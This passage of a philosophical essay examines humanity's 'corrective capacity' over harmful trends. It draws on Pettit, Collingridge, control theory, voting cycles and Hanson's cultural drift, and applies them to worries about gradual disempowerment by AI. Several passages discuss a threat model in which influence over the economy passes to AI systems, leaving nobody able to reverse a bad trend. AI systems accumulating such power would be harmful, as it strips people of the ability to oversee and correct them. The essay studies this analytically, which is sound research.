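Popper and Riker concentrate on elections. The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit added a form of control that citizens can use between elections and without a majority. In *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain* (2004), he treats democracy as a system for giving power to the public reasons that a people recognise, rather than to the will of the people as a single agent. Public reasons are considerations that citizens generally accept as relevant to what their government does, such as safety or fair treatment.

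A government can go wrong by overlooking a policy that these reasons support or by adopting one that they don't. Elections help with oversights, because parties looking for votes have an incentive to find popular policies that others have missed. They are worse at stopping bad policies, especially when the harm falls on a minority. Pettit therefore wants people to be able to contest decisions through courts, tribunals, ombudsmen and public protest.

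Pettit compares these two roles to those of an author and an editor. Voters are like authors because they indirectly help to decide what the government will do. People who contest decisions are like newspaper editors, who may not write a word of an article but can send it back for changes or refuse to print it. For example, the residents of a street on the route of a new motorway could challenge the plan in court, although they are far too few to win an election. Pettit thinks they are entitled to a fair hearing from someone who is not a party to the dispute, but not to a veto, because a state in which anyone could block anything would do very little.

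Pettit thinks that without this editorial role, people live under arbitrary power even when those in power treat them well. His standard example is a slave with a kind master. The master never interferes, but he could whenever he liked, so the slave depends on his goodwill. In later work Pettit proposed a test for whether citizens have escaped this condition. When a decision goes against them, they should be able to see it as tough luck, not as the work of a hostile or indifferent will.

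Pettit wants citizens to be both authors and editors, so his theory only partly supports the view that the power to correct course is the only control that matters. His authorial role is also more modest than choosing outcomes. Citizens who elect a parliament influence what it does, but they need not have chosen an overall result for their society or be able to bring one about.

### Decisions that people can take back

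Elections and lawsuits deal mainly with what governments do. Technologies can also harm people, but voters can't remove them in an election. David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) explains why they are hard to control, a problem now known as the Collingridge dilemma. As *Social Control of Technological Risks* summarises it, regulators who act early do not yet know enough about a technology's harmful effects, because many of these appear only after people have started to use it widely. By then, the technology has become hard to change.

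Technologies become hard to change partly because people build other things around them. In 1900 a city could have restricted cars easily, but few people could have foreseen traffic jams or smog. By the time these problems were obvious, families had moved to suburbs they could not leave without a car, shops had followed them, and many of the tramlines were gone. Restricting cars would then have required the city to change everything that had come to depend on them.

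Better forecasts would help with this, but Collingridge doubted that anyone could forecast well enough. He thought that people who make decisions about technology usually act in ignorance, meaning they cannot even put probabilities on what might happen. He advised them to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. A decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does little damage before they fix it.

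Suppose a city must choose between a tramline and a fleet of buses. If its forecast of passenger numbers is right, the tramline will bring a net benefit of 100 million and the buses 60 million. If the forecast is wrong, the city will lose 200 million on the tramline, because it cannot move the tracks, but only 10 million on the buses, because it can sell them. The buses are the better choice on average if the forecast has more than about a 17 per cent chance of being wrong. If nobody knows whether that chance is 5 per cent or 50, the city is in what Collingridge called ignorance, and he would favour the buses unless the case for trams was very strong.

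The example also shows that keeping a decision correctable costs money. If the forecast is right, the city will have given up 40 million for an option it never used. A city that always made this choice would never build a tramline or a sewer.

In Collingridge's theory, decision-makers, usually governments and large organisations, control technologies that are already in use as well as the decision to adopt them. If they lose this control, they may see that a technology is doing harm but be unable to afford to change it. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, reviews his work in light of more recent concerns about accountability and public engagement. These concerns matter here because the people a technology affects may have no control over it, even if its owners could easily change it.

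### A working definition

In all four theories, people can have an important kind of control without having chosen where they are going. The theories differ in what people control and which people control it.

| | What people control | Who has the control | What is lost without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popper | Whether a government stays in office | A majority of citizens | Peaceful reform, and responsibility for public life |
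| Riker | Whether officials stay in office | Whichever majority an election produces | A safeguard against tyranny, and responsive officials |
| Pettit | Particular laws and decisions | Any citizen or group with a complaint | Freedom from arbitrary power |
| Collingridge | Technologies already in use | Those who decide about technology | The means to repair harm once it is visible |

None of these quite fits the debate about gradual disempowerment. Voters can dismiss a government and find that its successor faces the same economic pressures. A court can overturn one decision while thousands of similar decisions go ahead. Collingridge comes closest, since the spread of a technology is a trend that may have no one in charge of it, but he says less about how the public as a whole could act. All four theories also deal mostly with states and organisations, while the worry about AI concerns humanity.

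A definition suited to that worry can still borrow from all of them. A group has corrective capacity over a trend if its members could notice if the trend went badly for them, and could then reverse or redirect it before a point of no return without taking on an unreasonable burden. A point of no return is a state beyond which no available action would reverse the trend.

The members of the group must hold this power themselves, either directly or through institutions that answer to them. If only a dictator or a foreign army could reverse the trend, the group depends on someone else's goodwill, like the slave with the kind master. The members' own judgement, given decent information, also settles whether things are going badly for them.

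Corrective capacity always applies to a particular trend. A town may be able to reverse the decline of its high street but not the warming of its climate. The answer to whether humanity has ever had corrective capacity may therefore differ from trend to trend.

Without limits on how long a reversal may take and how much people may sacrifice for it, the definition would count too many societies as having control. Almost every tyranny ends eventually, and the subjects of most tyrants could overthrow them if enough people were willing to die. Popper's condition that there be no bloodshed rules out such cases, and Collingridge's requirement that people can correct mistakes quickly and cheaply sets a similar limit. The right limits depend on the trend, since people could reasonably sacrifice far more to avoid extinction than to avoid ugly buildings.

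Consider again the village where each household digs its own well. Suppose the water level falls by a metre a year, and once it has fallen ten metres, salty water from deeper in the ground will permanently ruin every well. If the villagers measure the level each year and could agree within two years to pump less, they have corrective capacity even though nobody planned the wells. If nobody measures it and they first notice a problem in the ninth year, the salt will ruin the wells before they can agree on what to do.

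### Evidence for a power that nobody has used

An objector may reply that claims about what people could do are too easy to make. Smokers often say they could quit whenever they liked. If a group has never reversed a certain kind of trend, one might think that it can't, or that an ability it never uses makes no difference.

A power can be real even if it is never used, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Di Nucci suggests that an ability to intervene might also consist of certain dispositions, which can be real without ever being triggered. An unused power can also make a large difference to other people, as it does for the slave with the kind master.

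A case that Frankfurt himself described in 1969 might seem to favour the objector. In a simplified version, Black wants Jones to kill someone and secretly plans to force him if he hesitates. Jones kills the victim for his own reasons, so Black does nothing. Frankfurt concluded that Jones is responsible for the killing although he could not have avoided it, which suggests that the alternatives people never take matter less than they seem to. In another paper, Di Nucci argues that this conclusion is incompatible with Frankfurt's later view about guidance. If an action requires the power to intervene, and Black has taken that power from Jones, it is unclear whether Jones acted at all.

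The debate about collective control only requires separating responsibility from control. Jones may well deserve blame, but he had no control over whether the victim would live, while Black had that control and never used it.

People can easily claim an ability they don't have, as a smoker may when he boasts that he could quit at any time. The reason a power has gone unused can help show whether it exists. The coasting driver leaves the brake alone because he likes the way the car is going. If he saw a wall ahead, wanted to stop and still didn't brake, that would be good evidence that he couldn't. Likewise, when most members of a group have long agreed that a trend is harmful and have failed to change it, they can no longer explain the failure by saying they saw no need for change.

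If a society has never needed to reverse a serious bad trend, smaller uses of the same power, including deliberate tests, can give some evidence that it could. A government that has recalled a faulty medicine has shown that it can trace medicines and get them off the shelves, but not that it could do the same with a product on which half the economy depends. Smaller cases are better evidence the closer they come to the serious one in scale, speed and opposition.

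An unused power may also be visible in how the people subject to it behave. Brazilian mayors can serve only two terms in a row. Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan (2011) used audits of local governments to compare mayors who could stand for re-election with mayors who could not, and found that those who could stand again misappropriated 27 per cent fewer resources. The difference remained when they accounted for experience, which might have made second-term mayors better at stealing. Voters had not yet dismissed any of the first-term mayors, so the possibility of dismissal alone seems to have restrained them.

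Sometimes nobody can be sure that voters are able to remove a government until they do it. Botswana held regular elections after its independence in 1966, and the same party won every one for more than half a century. When the political scientist Adam Przeworski and his colleagues classified the world's governments in 2000, they did not count Botswana as a democracy, because nobody could know whether the ruling party would leave office if it lost. The party lost in 2024, and the president conceded and handed over power peacefully. Voters had probably had the ability to remove their government for years before that election confirmed it.

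Przeworski's caution was still reasonable, since other ruling parties have held elections until they lost one and then refused to leave office. Researchers can compare Botswana with other countries, and voters there will have further elections, but humanity has no other civilisation to compare itself with. If a global trend can pass a point of no return, people may get only one chance to find out whether they can reverse it.

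## What correcting course requires: noticing, deciding, intervening and time

Villagers who share a falling water table can lose their wells to salt in several ways. They may not measure the water, they may measure it but disagree about what the figures mean, or they may agree on a ration that half the households ignore. Better measurements would help only in the first case. Whether a group can correct its course depends on whether it can notice a problem, agree on a response and carry it out, and on how long these steps take together.

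Chin and colleagues list these parts in detail, drawing on cybernetics, the study of how machines, living things and organisations regulate themselves. Many of their examples concern thermostats and delivery drivers, but they also apply the list to humanity as a whole.

### Setting goals and reaching them

They define control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not bound to happen anyway, and to achieve those goals reliably. Aiming to travel faster than light does not put anyone in control, because nobody can do it. A lottery winner did not control the draw, because luck is not reliable. Humanity does not control the sunrise, because the sun would rise whatever anyone did.

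The goals in the definition can be much more modest than its apparent focus on choosing outcomes suggests. If a village aims to keep salt out of its wells and reliably does so, it has that much under control, even if it never chose anything else about its future. Chin and colleagues always treat control as relative to who has it and at what level.

They illustrate the levels with a tourist who meets heavy traffic on the way to the airport. If she books a later flight, she gives up one goal but saves the holiday. If she refuses to leave the blocked road, she loses both. Control therefore requires being able to reset goals as well as set them, and a group that cannot drop a goal will keep pursuing it after it becomes harmful. Resetting can also go wrong, as researchers who once aimed to publish good work may slide into aiming to publish a lot of it. Chin and colleagues link this shift to psychology's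 difficulties in reproducing its findings.

Setting goals is the first of their four requirements. The other three are needed to reach those goals: a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening; enough capacity to cope with obstacles; and parts whose aims fit those of the whole.

### The loop and where it breaks

A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with a target, switches the heating on or off, and then measures again. Each new measurement also picks up the effect of the last action. When people make a plan and never revisit it, they don't check what effect it had.

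Sensing can fail even when every instrument works. A political party that polls far ahead in a district may stop campaigning there and still be relying on the same poll months later, after a scandal has changed voters' minds. Or a bus company may plan its routes with data from its timetable app, which many elderly passengers do not use, and cut the services they depend on. The bus company's mistake is especially troubling for collective control because the missing data all concern the same kind of person, so a trend can go badly for the people nobody counts while the figures for everyone else look fine.

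Decisions can fail because a parliament is deadlocked, or because an official with too many options and too little time puts off choosing. People may also have the facts and choose badly. Engineers had recognised that the space shuttle Challenger's rubber seals might fail at low temperatures, but managers under pressure to keep to a schedule launched it on a cold morning in 1986, and everyone on board died. Other decisions go wrong because their effects feed back and grow, as when a microphone in front of its own loudspeaker picks up noise and the system amplifies it until nobody can hear the speaker. To avoid this, decision-makers need a reasonable idea of how the world will respond to what they do.

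Even a good decision can fail if the action is late or misplaced. A doctor may prescribe the right antibiotic, but the infection may still spread if the drug arrives too late. France's Maginot Line was arguably a sophisticated defence where it stood, but in 1940 the German army went round it through Belgium.

Correcting course requires all three steps to work, so the whole loop can be much less reliable than any one of them. If each step works four times in five, independently of the others, the loop works only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). A group that fails can try again, and its chance of succeeding at least once rises to about 76 per cent with two attempts and 88 per cent with three, provided that one failure does not make the next more likely. A less competent society with time for several attempts may therefore correct more of its mistakes than a more competent one with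 time for only one.

### Enough responses, and people who will carry them out

A boiler that heats a house through an ordinary winter may be too weak for a blizzard. The British psychiatrist and cyberneticist Ross Ashby stated more generally, in his law of requisite variety, that a regulator needs a range of responses that matches the range of disturbances it faces. Chin and colleagues consider speed as well as power, because a thermostat that took one reading a year would be useless however strong the boiler was.

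Chin and colleagues also separate what a system can do from what it will do in practice, and hold that only the responses it will really use count towards control. In 2014 the Swiss air force had jets that could fly at night, but it operated only during office hours, so the country had to rely on France and Italy when an incident occurred outside them. Frankfurt's coasting driver passes this test because he would brake if he saw a wall. A government with the legal power to break up a dominant company fails it if no minister would dare to use that power.

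The number of problems matters too. An office that can easily answer one freedom-of-information request may miss every deadline when a thousand arrive together. Similarly, a country might be able to correct any one of ten harmful trends but not all ten at once, if they all need time from the same parliament, courts and experts. Its success in dealing with such trends one at a time would then be weak evidence that it can handle them together.

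Chin and colleagues treat a democratic society's ability to correct its own mistakes as a case of requisite variety. Opinions and conditions change continuously, but voters can act only every few years. If elections are too far apart, or if a leader who attacks the system can't be removed between them, the society's responses no longer match what it has to deal with.

Fourth, a correction depends on the people and organisations that have to carry it out. If a delivery driver steals the parcels in his truck, the company has lost control of its deliveries even though the driver still controls the truck. Incentives help only as far as they reward the right thing. The American bank Wells Fargo rewarded staff according to how many accounts each customer held, so some staff opened fake accounts. Two departments can also undo each other's work while both serve the same employer, as when one manager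 dismisses staff to cut costs and another hires staff to raise output.

Tighter discipline is only a partial answer, because it tends to reduce the range of responses. A driver who must stay on a set route cannot get round a closed road. Chin and colleagues connect this trade-off with what Di Nucci calls the control paradox, in which people sometimes have to give up control over details to keep control of what matters more. In the village, a strict ration for every household would be easy to enforce but might leave nobody free to water a crop that would otherwise die.

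### Failures that people can recover from

No one could meet all four requirements perfectly. Goals may prove unattainable, control loops malfunction, some disturbances are too large for any response, and delegating a task means giving up some power over it. Chin and colleagues conclude that total control is an illusion for any person or group. The control people do have is partial, like that of a shepherd who controls a flock with a good dog but doesn't control each sheep.

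This weakens the claim that humanity was never in control, at least if control means certainty about every outcome. No driver, company or government has ever had that certainty, so lacking it doesn't set humanity apart. It is more useful to ask how much control humanity has had by the standards people apply to anyone else.

Chin and colleagues propose that the standard should be whether a failure is recoverable. They use the sinking of the Titanic to show how failure at one level can spread to the next. The ship could have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments, but the iceberg opened more than that. Even then, with enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation, the passengers would probably have reached New York. Well over half of them died because the flooding sank the ship and no further safeguard was big enough to contain that failure.

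Chin and colleagues describe this idea as largely an extension of Lyapunov stability, named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. In his sense, a state of rest is stable if the system stays close to it after any small enough disturbance. Chin and colleagues are interested in whether failures die down or grow. They think people should design institutions to absorb failures, because no one can prevent them all.

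The paper acknowledges that humanity fits its framework badly. Humanity has no central authority, explicit objectives or deliberately designed control loop, and its goals emerge from billions of people trading, arguing and imitating one another. The paper still says humanity can have control, which at this scale means the collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine its future, and that it has largely been "in the driver's seat" throughout history. As evidence that humanity can set such goals, the paper cites institutions like the United Nations, with its development goals, and treaties such as the Kyoto Protocol. These show that many governments can agree on an aim, but that is far from choosing the direction of history. The repair of the ozone layer, which the paper mentions in a footnote, is better evidence of a control loop that worked from beginning to end.

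Their more persuasive suggestion is that humanity has been resilient because its parts vary. Different peoples and institutions have tended to fail for unrelated reasons, so when some failed, the rest could carry on. Suppose ten countries each have a 30 per cent chance of mishandling some danger. If their failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is about six in a million. If all ten rely on the same faulty advice, it could be as high as 30 per cent. This protection needs no collective decision, and survivors do not always rescue the others. But it reduces the number of failures that humanity has to correct together, which is useful because humanity has no central control loop.

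### Steering only what would run away

Control engineers have a precise way to show that people can correct a system without being able to choose where it goes. Suppose two numbers, x1 and x2, measure how far something has strayed from where people want it, so that zero means no deviation. They change as follows:

x1' = −x1

x2' = x2 + b·u

The dash means "rate of change". The input, u, is whatever people do to influence the system, and b is how strongly it works. The first equation has no u, so no input can affect x1. It shrinks by itself, halving about every 0.7 units of time. Without input, x2 doubles in the same time, but people can use u to push it back.

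Engineers call a system controllable if some input can take it from any state to any other in a finite time. This system is not controllable, because no input can move x1 from 1 to 3, or even hold it at 1. A system is stabilisable if, from any starting point, some input will make all its deviations approach zero. This is a weaker requirement, as Peet explains in *Modern Control Systems*, a university lecture course. A system meets it exactly when the part that no input can reach settles by itself. Here that part is x1, which does settle, and an input can bring x2 towards zero, so the system is stabilisable.

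The two engineering terms correspond roughly to the two senses of control. Someone who could take a society to any state would have authorship of outcomes. Someone who can act only on x2 lacks that power but can still correct every deviation that would otherwise grow. x1 returns to zero without their help, just as Hayek's tin market adjusts without it, so they have less to do. If the first equation were x1' = x1 instead, deviations in x1 would grow and nobody could stop them.

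Peet's definition of stabilisability places no limit on the input, which is unrealistic for a society. Suppose the input u must stay between −1 and 1. If x2 is positive, the strongest possible input reduces its growth by b, so x2 falls only while it is smaller than b.

With b = 1, a deviation of 0.8 is recoverable. At full effort it initially changes at a rate of 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, then falls faster and reaches zero after about 1.6 units of time. With b = 0.5, the same deviation initially grows at a rate of 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, even at full effort. If the deviation x2 exactly equals b, people can hold it steady but cannot reduce it.

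Debt works the same way. Someone who owes £8,000 at 10 per cent interest a year owes another £800 in the first year. If interest and payments are continuous, a borrower who can pay £1,000 a year will clear the debt in about 16 years, but one who can pay only £500 a year never will, because the interest exceeds the payments.

The point of no return thus depends on the response as well as on the problem. If x2 is 0.8 and b falls from 1 to 0.5, people pass the point of no return even though the deviation has not changed, and measuring only the harm would not reveal this. This matters for the worry that people will slowly lose influence, because that loss could make a trend irreversible before the trend looked any worse.

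Much more complicated systems have a similar limit. *Saturated feedback stabilizability to trajectories for the Schlögl parabolic equation* (2021) includes a proof for a parabolic equation, a type that describes processes such as the spread of heat. If the system is unstable when left alone and the strength of the input has any fixed limit, no method of control can bring it back exponentially fast from every starting state. Stein's lecture to control engineers, *Respect the Unstable* (1989), also dealt with fundamental limits on control. Engineers therefore regard an unstable system with a limited controller as safe only within some distance of its target.

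### How long people can wait

The equations also show why time matters, since a deviation that starts at 0.1 reaches 1 in about 2.3 units of time if nobody acts. A simpler model shows the effect of delay more clearly, though its numbers are only illustrative and do not measure any real trend.

Suppose harm starts at zero and grows by 2 units a year, and the point of no return is 50 units. After 15 years, people begin to remove 5 units a year while the trend continues to add 2. Those 15 years are the correction lag, the time from the start of a harmful trend to the first effective action against it. Harm peaks at 2 × 15 = 30 units, then falls by 3 a year and reaches zero 10 years later.

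The table compares this case with three others.

| Growth a year | Correction lag | Removed a year | Harm when action starts | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 years | 5 | 30 | Gone 10 years later |
| 4 | 15 years | 5 | 60 | Too late: harm passed 50 after 12.5 years |
| 4 | 5 years | 5 | 20 | Gone 20 years later |
| 2 | 15 years | 1.5 | 30 | Harm keeps growing by 0.5 a year |

People can correct course only if the yearly growth in harm multiplied by the lag stays below the point of no return, and their action removes harm faster than the trend adds it. Stronger action cannot make up for starting too late. If harm grows by 4 a year and the lag is 15 years, doubling the yearly removal from 5 to 10 doesn't help, because harm passes the point of no return, 50, before anyone starts. Cutting the lag to 5 years makes recovery possible even with a yearly removal of 5.

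Acting early cannot make up for a response that is too weak either. If people can remove only 1.5 a year against growth of 2, they never reverse the harm, even if they start on the first day. In that sense they are past the point of no return from the beginning. Starting early would still delay the harm. It would reach 50 after 100 years, rather than after 55 years if they waited 15 years to act, and they might use the extra decades to find a stronger response.

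Comparing the first two cases also shows that a group can lack corrective capacity even when its institutions are as quick and as strong as before, because the trend is faster. The institutions can take up to 25 years to respond when growth is 2 a year, but only 12.5 years when it is 4.

A lag has parts as well. Suppose the 15 years consist of eight to notice the harm, four to decide what to do, and three to carry out the decision. If harm grows by 4 a year, cutting the last step from three years to one leaves a lag of 13 years and a peak of 52, which is just too late. Better monitoring that cut the first step from eight years to five would leave a lag of 12 years and a peak of 48. Chin and colleagues say that AI development has outpaced regulation, which is an example of a growing lag.

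However, they also suggest that slow international institutions may be an advantage when humanity is changing its goals, because the delay allows people to check that the new goals are better. People who act too quickly may reverse a trend that was doing no harm. How long they can safely deliberate depends on the trend. Twenty years of deliberation would leave some time to act in the first case in the table, but none in the second.

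### What the models leave out

In both models, everyone knows what counts as harm and how much of it there is. Real groups often disagree about whether a trend is bad, and those who benefit from it have reasons to prolong the argument. The models also represent the group as one actor with one kind of response. They leave out rivals who work against the response, and the possibility that the people harmed may not be the ones who could stop the harm. They also leave out the burden of acting, which could be unreasonable even when the response is strong enough.

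People who act on old information may also correct too much. Someone in an unfamiliar shower turns up the heat, feels no change for ten seconds, turns it up again and gets scalded. If the villagers' figures were five years out of date, they would keep rationing water for five years after the level had recovered.

The point of no return is rarely known in advance. Suppose it is equally likely to lie anywhere between 20 and 80, so that 50 is only the average. A peak of 30, which was safe in the first case, would then have a one-in-six chance of being too high. With growth of 2 a year, each further year of delay would add about 3 percentage points to that chance, so waiting would not become obviously wrong in any particular year.

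The strength of the response may also change. Mounting harm can alarm people into doing more, as when a serious accident leads to stricter rules. It can also damage the means of repair, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. Suppose that every 10 units of harm reduce what people can remove by 1 unit a year. With no harm they could remove 5 units a year, but with 30 units of harm they could remove only 2, as much as the trend adds. The point of no return would then be 30 units instead of 50, and a group that waited 15 years to act could only keep the harm from growing.

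## Whether correcting course is itself a way of choosing outcomes

Any group that reverses a bad trend must judge the trend bad, which requires a view about how things ought to be. Villagers who ration water to keep salt out of their wells, for example, have already agreed that they want the water to stay fresh. A critic of the distinction between authorship and corrective capacity can conclude that a group acting on such a view is choosing an outcome, so the two are the same thing. If so, anyone who admits that humanity never had full authorship must admit that it never had corrective capacity either.

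Chin and colleagues' definition of control seems to support the critic. They count any desired state of the world, or any non-empty set of desired states, as a goal. A village with fresh wells can be run in many ways, but those ways together form a set, so keeping the salt out is a goal like any other.

Correcting course requires a group to want something, as the critic says, but it requires much less agreement than choosing an outcome. The group only has to agree to reject the present result, just as a diner can send back a bad oyster without knowing what to order instead.

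### Four options for the village

Suppose the village has equal numbers of farmers, potters and innkeepers. They could ration water by land (A), charge for it by the bucket (B), pipe it from the river at shared expense (C), or keep pumping until the wells turn salty (D). The farmers rank these options A, B, C, D from best to worst. The potters rank them B, C, A, D, and the innkeepers rank them C, A, B, D.

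| Current arrangement | Proposed replacement | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | A, B or C | Everyone | Nobody |
| A | C | Potters and innkeepers | Farmers |
| C | B | Farmers and potters | Innkeepers |
| B | A | Farmers and innkeepers | Potters |

Every group prefers each of the other options to D, so they can all agree to leave D without agreeing on where to go. They could even choose among the other three options by drawing lots. If each group gives its first choice 3 points, its second 2, its third 1 and D none, a fair draw gives each group an average of 2 points. The village can therefore correct its course away from D, even though its majority preferences among the other three options form a cycle.

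Now suppose the villagers have sealed the deepest wells, so that D is no longer possible, and are living under A. Majorities of two to one replace A with C, C with B, and B with A again. The winners of each vote see it as a correction, but the village never settles on any of the three.

This can do damage. Suppose each change takes half a point from every group. The votes still pass, because each winning group gains a full point from the change. After two rounds the village is back at A, which is worth 3 points to the farmers, 2 to the innkeepers and 1 to the potters, but each group has lost 3 points along the way, so nobody is better off than they would have been with salty wells.

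So a group can have the power to dismiss any arrangement and still be unable to correct its course. If it calls an arrangement bad whenever a majority would prefer something else, it will call every arrangement in the cycle bad. It needs a minimum standard that nearly everyone agrees must be met.

A stricter voting rule can prevent the cycle. If the village requires more than two-thirds of the votes for any change, it can still leave D but will stay with whatever it adopts next. This doesn't work in general, because ten groups could rank ten options in the same rotating pattern, and for every option, nine of the groups would vote to replace it with another. Only unanimity prevents cycles for any number of options, but it would let a single bottled-water merchant keep the village at D.

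### When agreeing on what to leave is enough

In September 1932 the German parliament voted by 512 to 42 against the government of Franz von Papen. Communists and Nazis voted together, though they could never have agreed on who should govern instead. West Germany's constitution of 1949 therefore allows parliament to remove a chancellor only by electing a successor. The rule stops a majority from removing a chancellor when opposing him is all they agree on, but a bad chancellor may survive because his opponents cannot agree on a replacement. The rule would make little sense if rejecting a government and choosing one were the same ability.

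A shared rejection of the current course is enough to correct it when nearly everyone would prefer any likely replacement and people can abandon the course before agreeing on a new one. The village meets the first condition but could easily fail the second. If the farmers accept only A, and the others insist on B or C, the argument adds to the correction lag and the salt may arrive before it ends. If one of the likely replacements is as bad as D, people also need to agree on which replacement to adopt.

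*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes two forms that disempowerment by AI could take. In "absolute" disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks rich. Hardly anyone would choose this. In "relative" disempowerment, people keep their wealth, perhaps through redistribution, but lose influence over where the economy is going. People would disagree about whether the wealth makes up for the lost influence. If relative disempowerment can later become absolute, they might agree to change course only after they had lost the means to do so.

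### Many small corrections

The critic can grant that a single correction doesn't amount to choosing an outcome, but argue that a long series of corrections does. A society that keeps removing what it dislikes might, after a century or two, end up with a world of its own making, much as a sculptor makes a statue only by removing stone.

Between 1832 and 1928, Britain's Parliament widened the right to vote in five major steps, each in response to complaints about who was still left out. It had the power to make each change but no plan for the whole series. Lord John Russell, who had introduced the reform bill in the Commons, was later nicknamed "Finality Jack" for insisting that the 1832 act was final, though he went on to propose further reform. By 1928 men and women had the vote on equal terms, a result that hardly anyone in the parliament of 1832 wanted. Some campaigners outside Parliament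 had sought a much wider vote from early on, but they could not bring it about alone.

The end point of such a series can also depend on the order of the steps. Suppose the villagers' wishes stay the same, but the village forbids a return to any arrangement it has already rejected. If it starts with A, it moves to C and finishes with B. If it starts with B, it moves to A and finishes with C, and if it starts with C, it moves to B and finishes with A. In every case, two of the three groups would rather have kept the first arrangement, so it would be strange to call the final one the village's choice.

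The order in which people make corrections does not always affect the result. A hiker in thick fog who always walks uphill will reach the summit from any starting point if there is only one hill, but if there are several, the top she reaches depends on where she starts. Votes on a single tax rate can resemble the case with one hill, because the middle voter's favourite rate beats every other. Once that rate is put to a vote, it wins, and no later vote replaces it. In such cases the critic is right, since repeated correction brings people to the result they would have chosen if asked at the start.

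Chin and colleagues also allow that a group can have goals it never stated. They say that mathematics as a field pursues mathematical truth. The field never set itself this aim, but an observer can infer it from what mathematicians do. Someone might similarly infer that a society that has spent centuries removing causes of early death is aiming at long life. Chin and colleagues admit that such inferences may be rather subjective. Hindsight makes them more so, because wherever a society ends up, someone can say it was heading there. A better test is whether the society would have reached the same place from a different start or after a setback. The hiker on a single hill passes this test, but the villagers don't.

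### Who is able to correct

Humanity is too large for everyone to meet, as the villagers can, and the power to correct a global trend may belong to a few states or firms. If one household owned the only sluice that could refill the village's groundwater, the others would depend on its goodwill and be unable to correct course themselves.

A small group can have the power to correct course without leaving everyone else helpless, as long as those who suffer from a trend can get the group to act. A few hundred firefighters can protect a whole city because anyone can call them and they may not refuse to help people they dislike. International institutions often don't give those who suffer this kind of influence. Any of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution, so the Council cannot act against a trend that harms most of the world if one of the five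 wants it to continue. The people of Tuvalu, a low-lying island state in the Pacific, can see the sea rising but have almost no emissions of their own to cut.

Technology can concentrate the power to correct course even further. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that, by late 2025, three companies supplied 88 per cent of the market in which businesses pay to use large language models in their own software. If those models shared a harmful flaw, the three companies could repair most of the damage quickly, but everyone else would have to persuade or compel them to do it, or hope that they did.

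Assadi names three conditions that could in principle stop competition from pushing the world toward an outcome almost nobody wants: a world government, strong coordination among states, or a strong advantage for defenders over attackers. A world government would hold the power to correct course centrally, while coordinated states would share it. If defence were easy enough, each community could keep or change its own way of life without fearing its neighbours. Humanity as a whole would then decide very little, but many people could correct their own communities' mistakes, as long as the harm did not cross borders.

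Correcting course is still different from choosing outcomes, and the power to choose has also belonged mostly to a few people. But much of the corrective power that AI might take away belongs to some groups and not others, and this changes what someone who fears disempowerment can claim. Kulveit and colleagues observe that the debate about AI and the economy often concerns power gathering in the hands of a few people, and they add that much of it might pass to AI systems instead. If a few people held the power, they could still correct a bad trend, though most people could not make them do it. If AI systems held it, there might be nobody left who could correct the trend.

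### When the standard itself moves

A group may keep every power to correct its course but never use it, because its idea of a bad result has changed along with the results. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, fears that this is already happening through what he calls cultural drift. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* outlines a 2024 talk in which he argued that competition between many separate cultures used to weed out habits that served people badly. Over the past two centuries the number of separate cultures has fallen greatly, and famine and war now eliminate fewer of them. Values still change within the few large cultures that remain, but there is much less to stop harmful changes.

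In *Abstraction Worsens Drift*, Hanson adds that modern people tend to inherit general ideals instead of specific rituals. They infer these ideals from how others behave, and each person infers something slightly different. Errors in these inferences can cancel out if people make them independently. If 10,000 people each misjudge an ideal by about 10 units in random directions, their average will be off by only about 0.1, but if they all learn it from the same film, the average could be off by the full 10. Hanson thinks people often learn their values from shared sources such as films, songs and famous historical events.

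The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described a milder problem in 1995. Each generation of researchers treated the fish stocks at the start of its career as normal, so a very long decline looked modest to all of them. But they still wanted plentiful fish, and they could learn from old records what had been lost. Records are less useful to people who have stopped wanting what the records describe. Even so, Hanson is some evidence that people can notice drift from inside a culture. In a passage quoted in *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, he writes that he deeply loves his culture and has come to see it as broken.

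Hanson's clearest example of a harmful trend is falling fertility. In *How Weak Is Cultural Evolution?* he argues that healthy species do not shrink in times of peace and plenty. Many people see the same trend as a sign that women can now decide how many children to have. Hanson judges a culture by whether its habits are adaptive, which roughly means that they help it last and spread. This standard has the advantage of staying fixed while values change. But conquest and forced marriage can also help a culture spread, so most people have good reason to want more from a culture. Fertility may also be a poor example of a changing standard. In many rich countries, people say in surveys that they want more children than they end up having, so they fall short by their own present standard and could notice it.

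A reader of *Abstraction Worsens Drift* asked whether drift might be good, since people from 1500 would be horrified to see women voting and owning land. It is hard to say whether to judge drift by the earlier standards or the later ones. Abolishing slavery would have been wrong by the earlier standards, but approval by the later ones doesn't show that a change was good either, because someone who has joined a cult also approves of having joined. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that culture shapes the preferences by which people judge it, though they think one can still study how different cultural patterns affect people's welfare.

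One way to address this is to judge a change in values by how people came to change their minds. Abolitionists argued in public against powerful opponents, and people who had escaped slavery described what it was like. A cult usually keeps its members away from critics and makes it hard to leave. On this view, a change in values is legitimate if people could hear the case against it at the time and could still go back afterwards, and it is a failure if either was blocked. The test is therefore whether people have corrective capacity over their own values.

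The test gives no clear answer in some cases. Chin and colleagues describe a 2023 field experiment with about 5,000 users of the social network X. Switching on the algorithmic feed moved users' political attitudes in a conservative direction, and switching back to a chronological feed, though easy, did not reverse the change. Nobody stopped these users from hearing other opinions, but they had not chosen what the algorithm showed them. A shift in the opposite direction would raise the same doubt.

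Hanson's remedy seems at first to support the critic. In *Culture-Guiding Futarchy*, he says that most solutions to drift offer humanity "little conscious collective control over its future". He prefers an exception, futarchy, a form of government in which people agree on a measure of success and betting markets identify the policies likely to score best on it. About 30 per cent of the measure would depend on a long-term goal that people could treat as sacred, such as the date when a million people live in space. The rest would cover ordinary concerns like peace and income. A society would have to choose a long-term goal in advance to keep noticing its mistakes.

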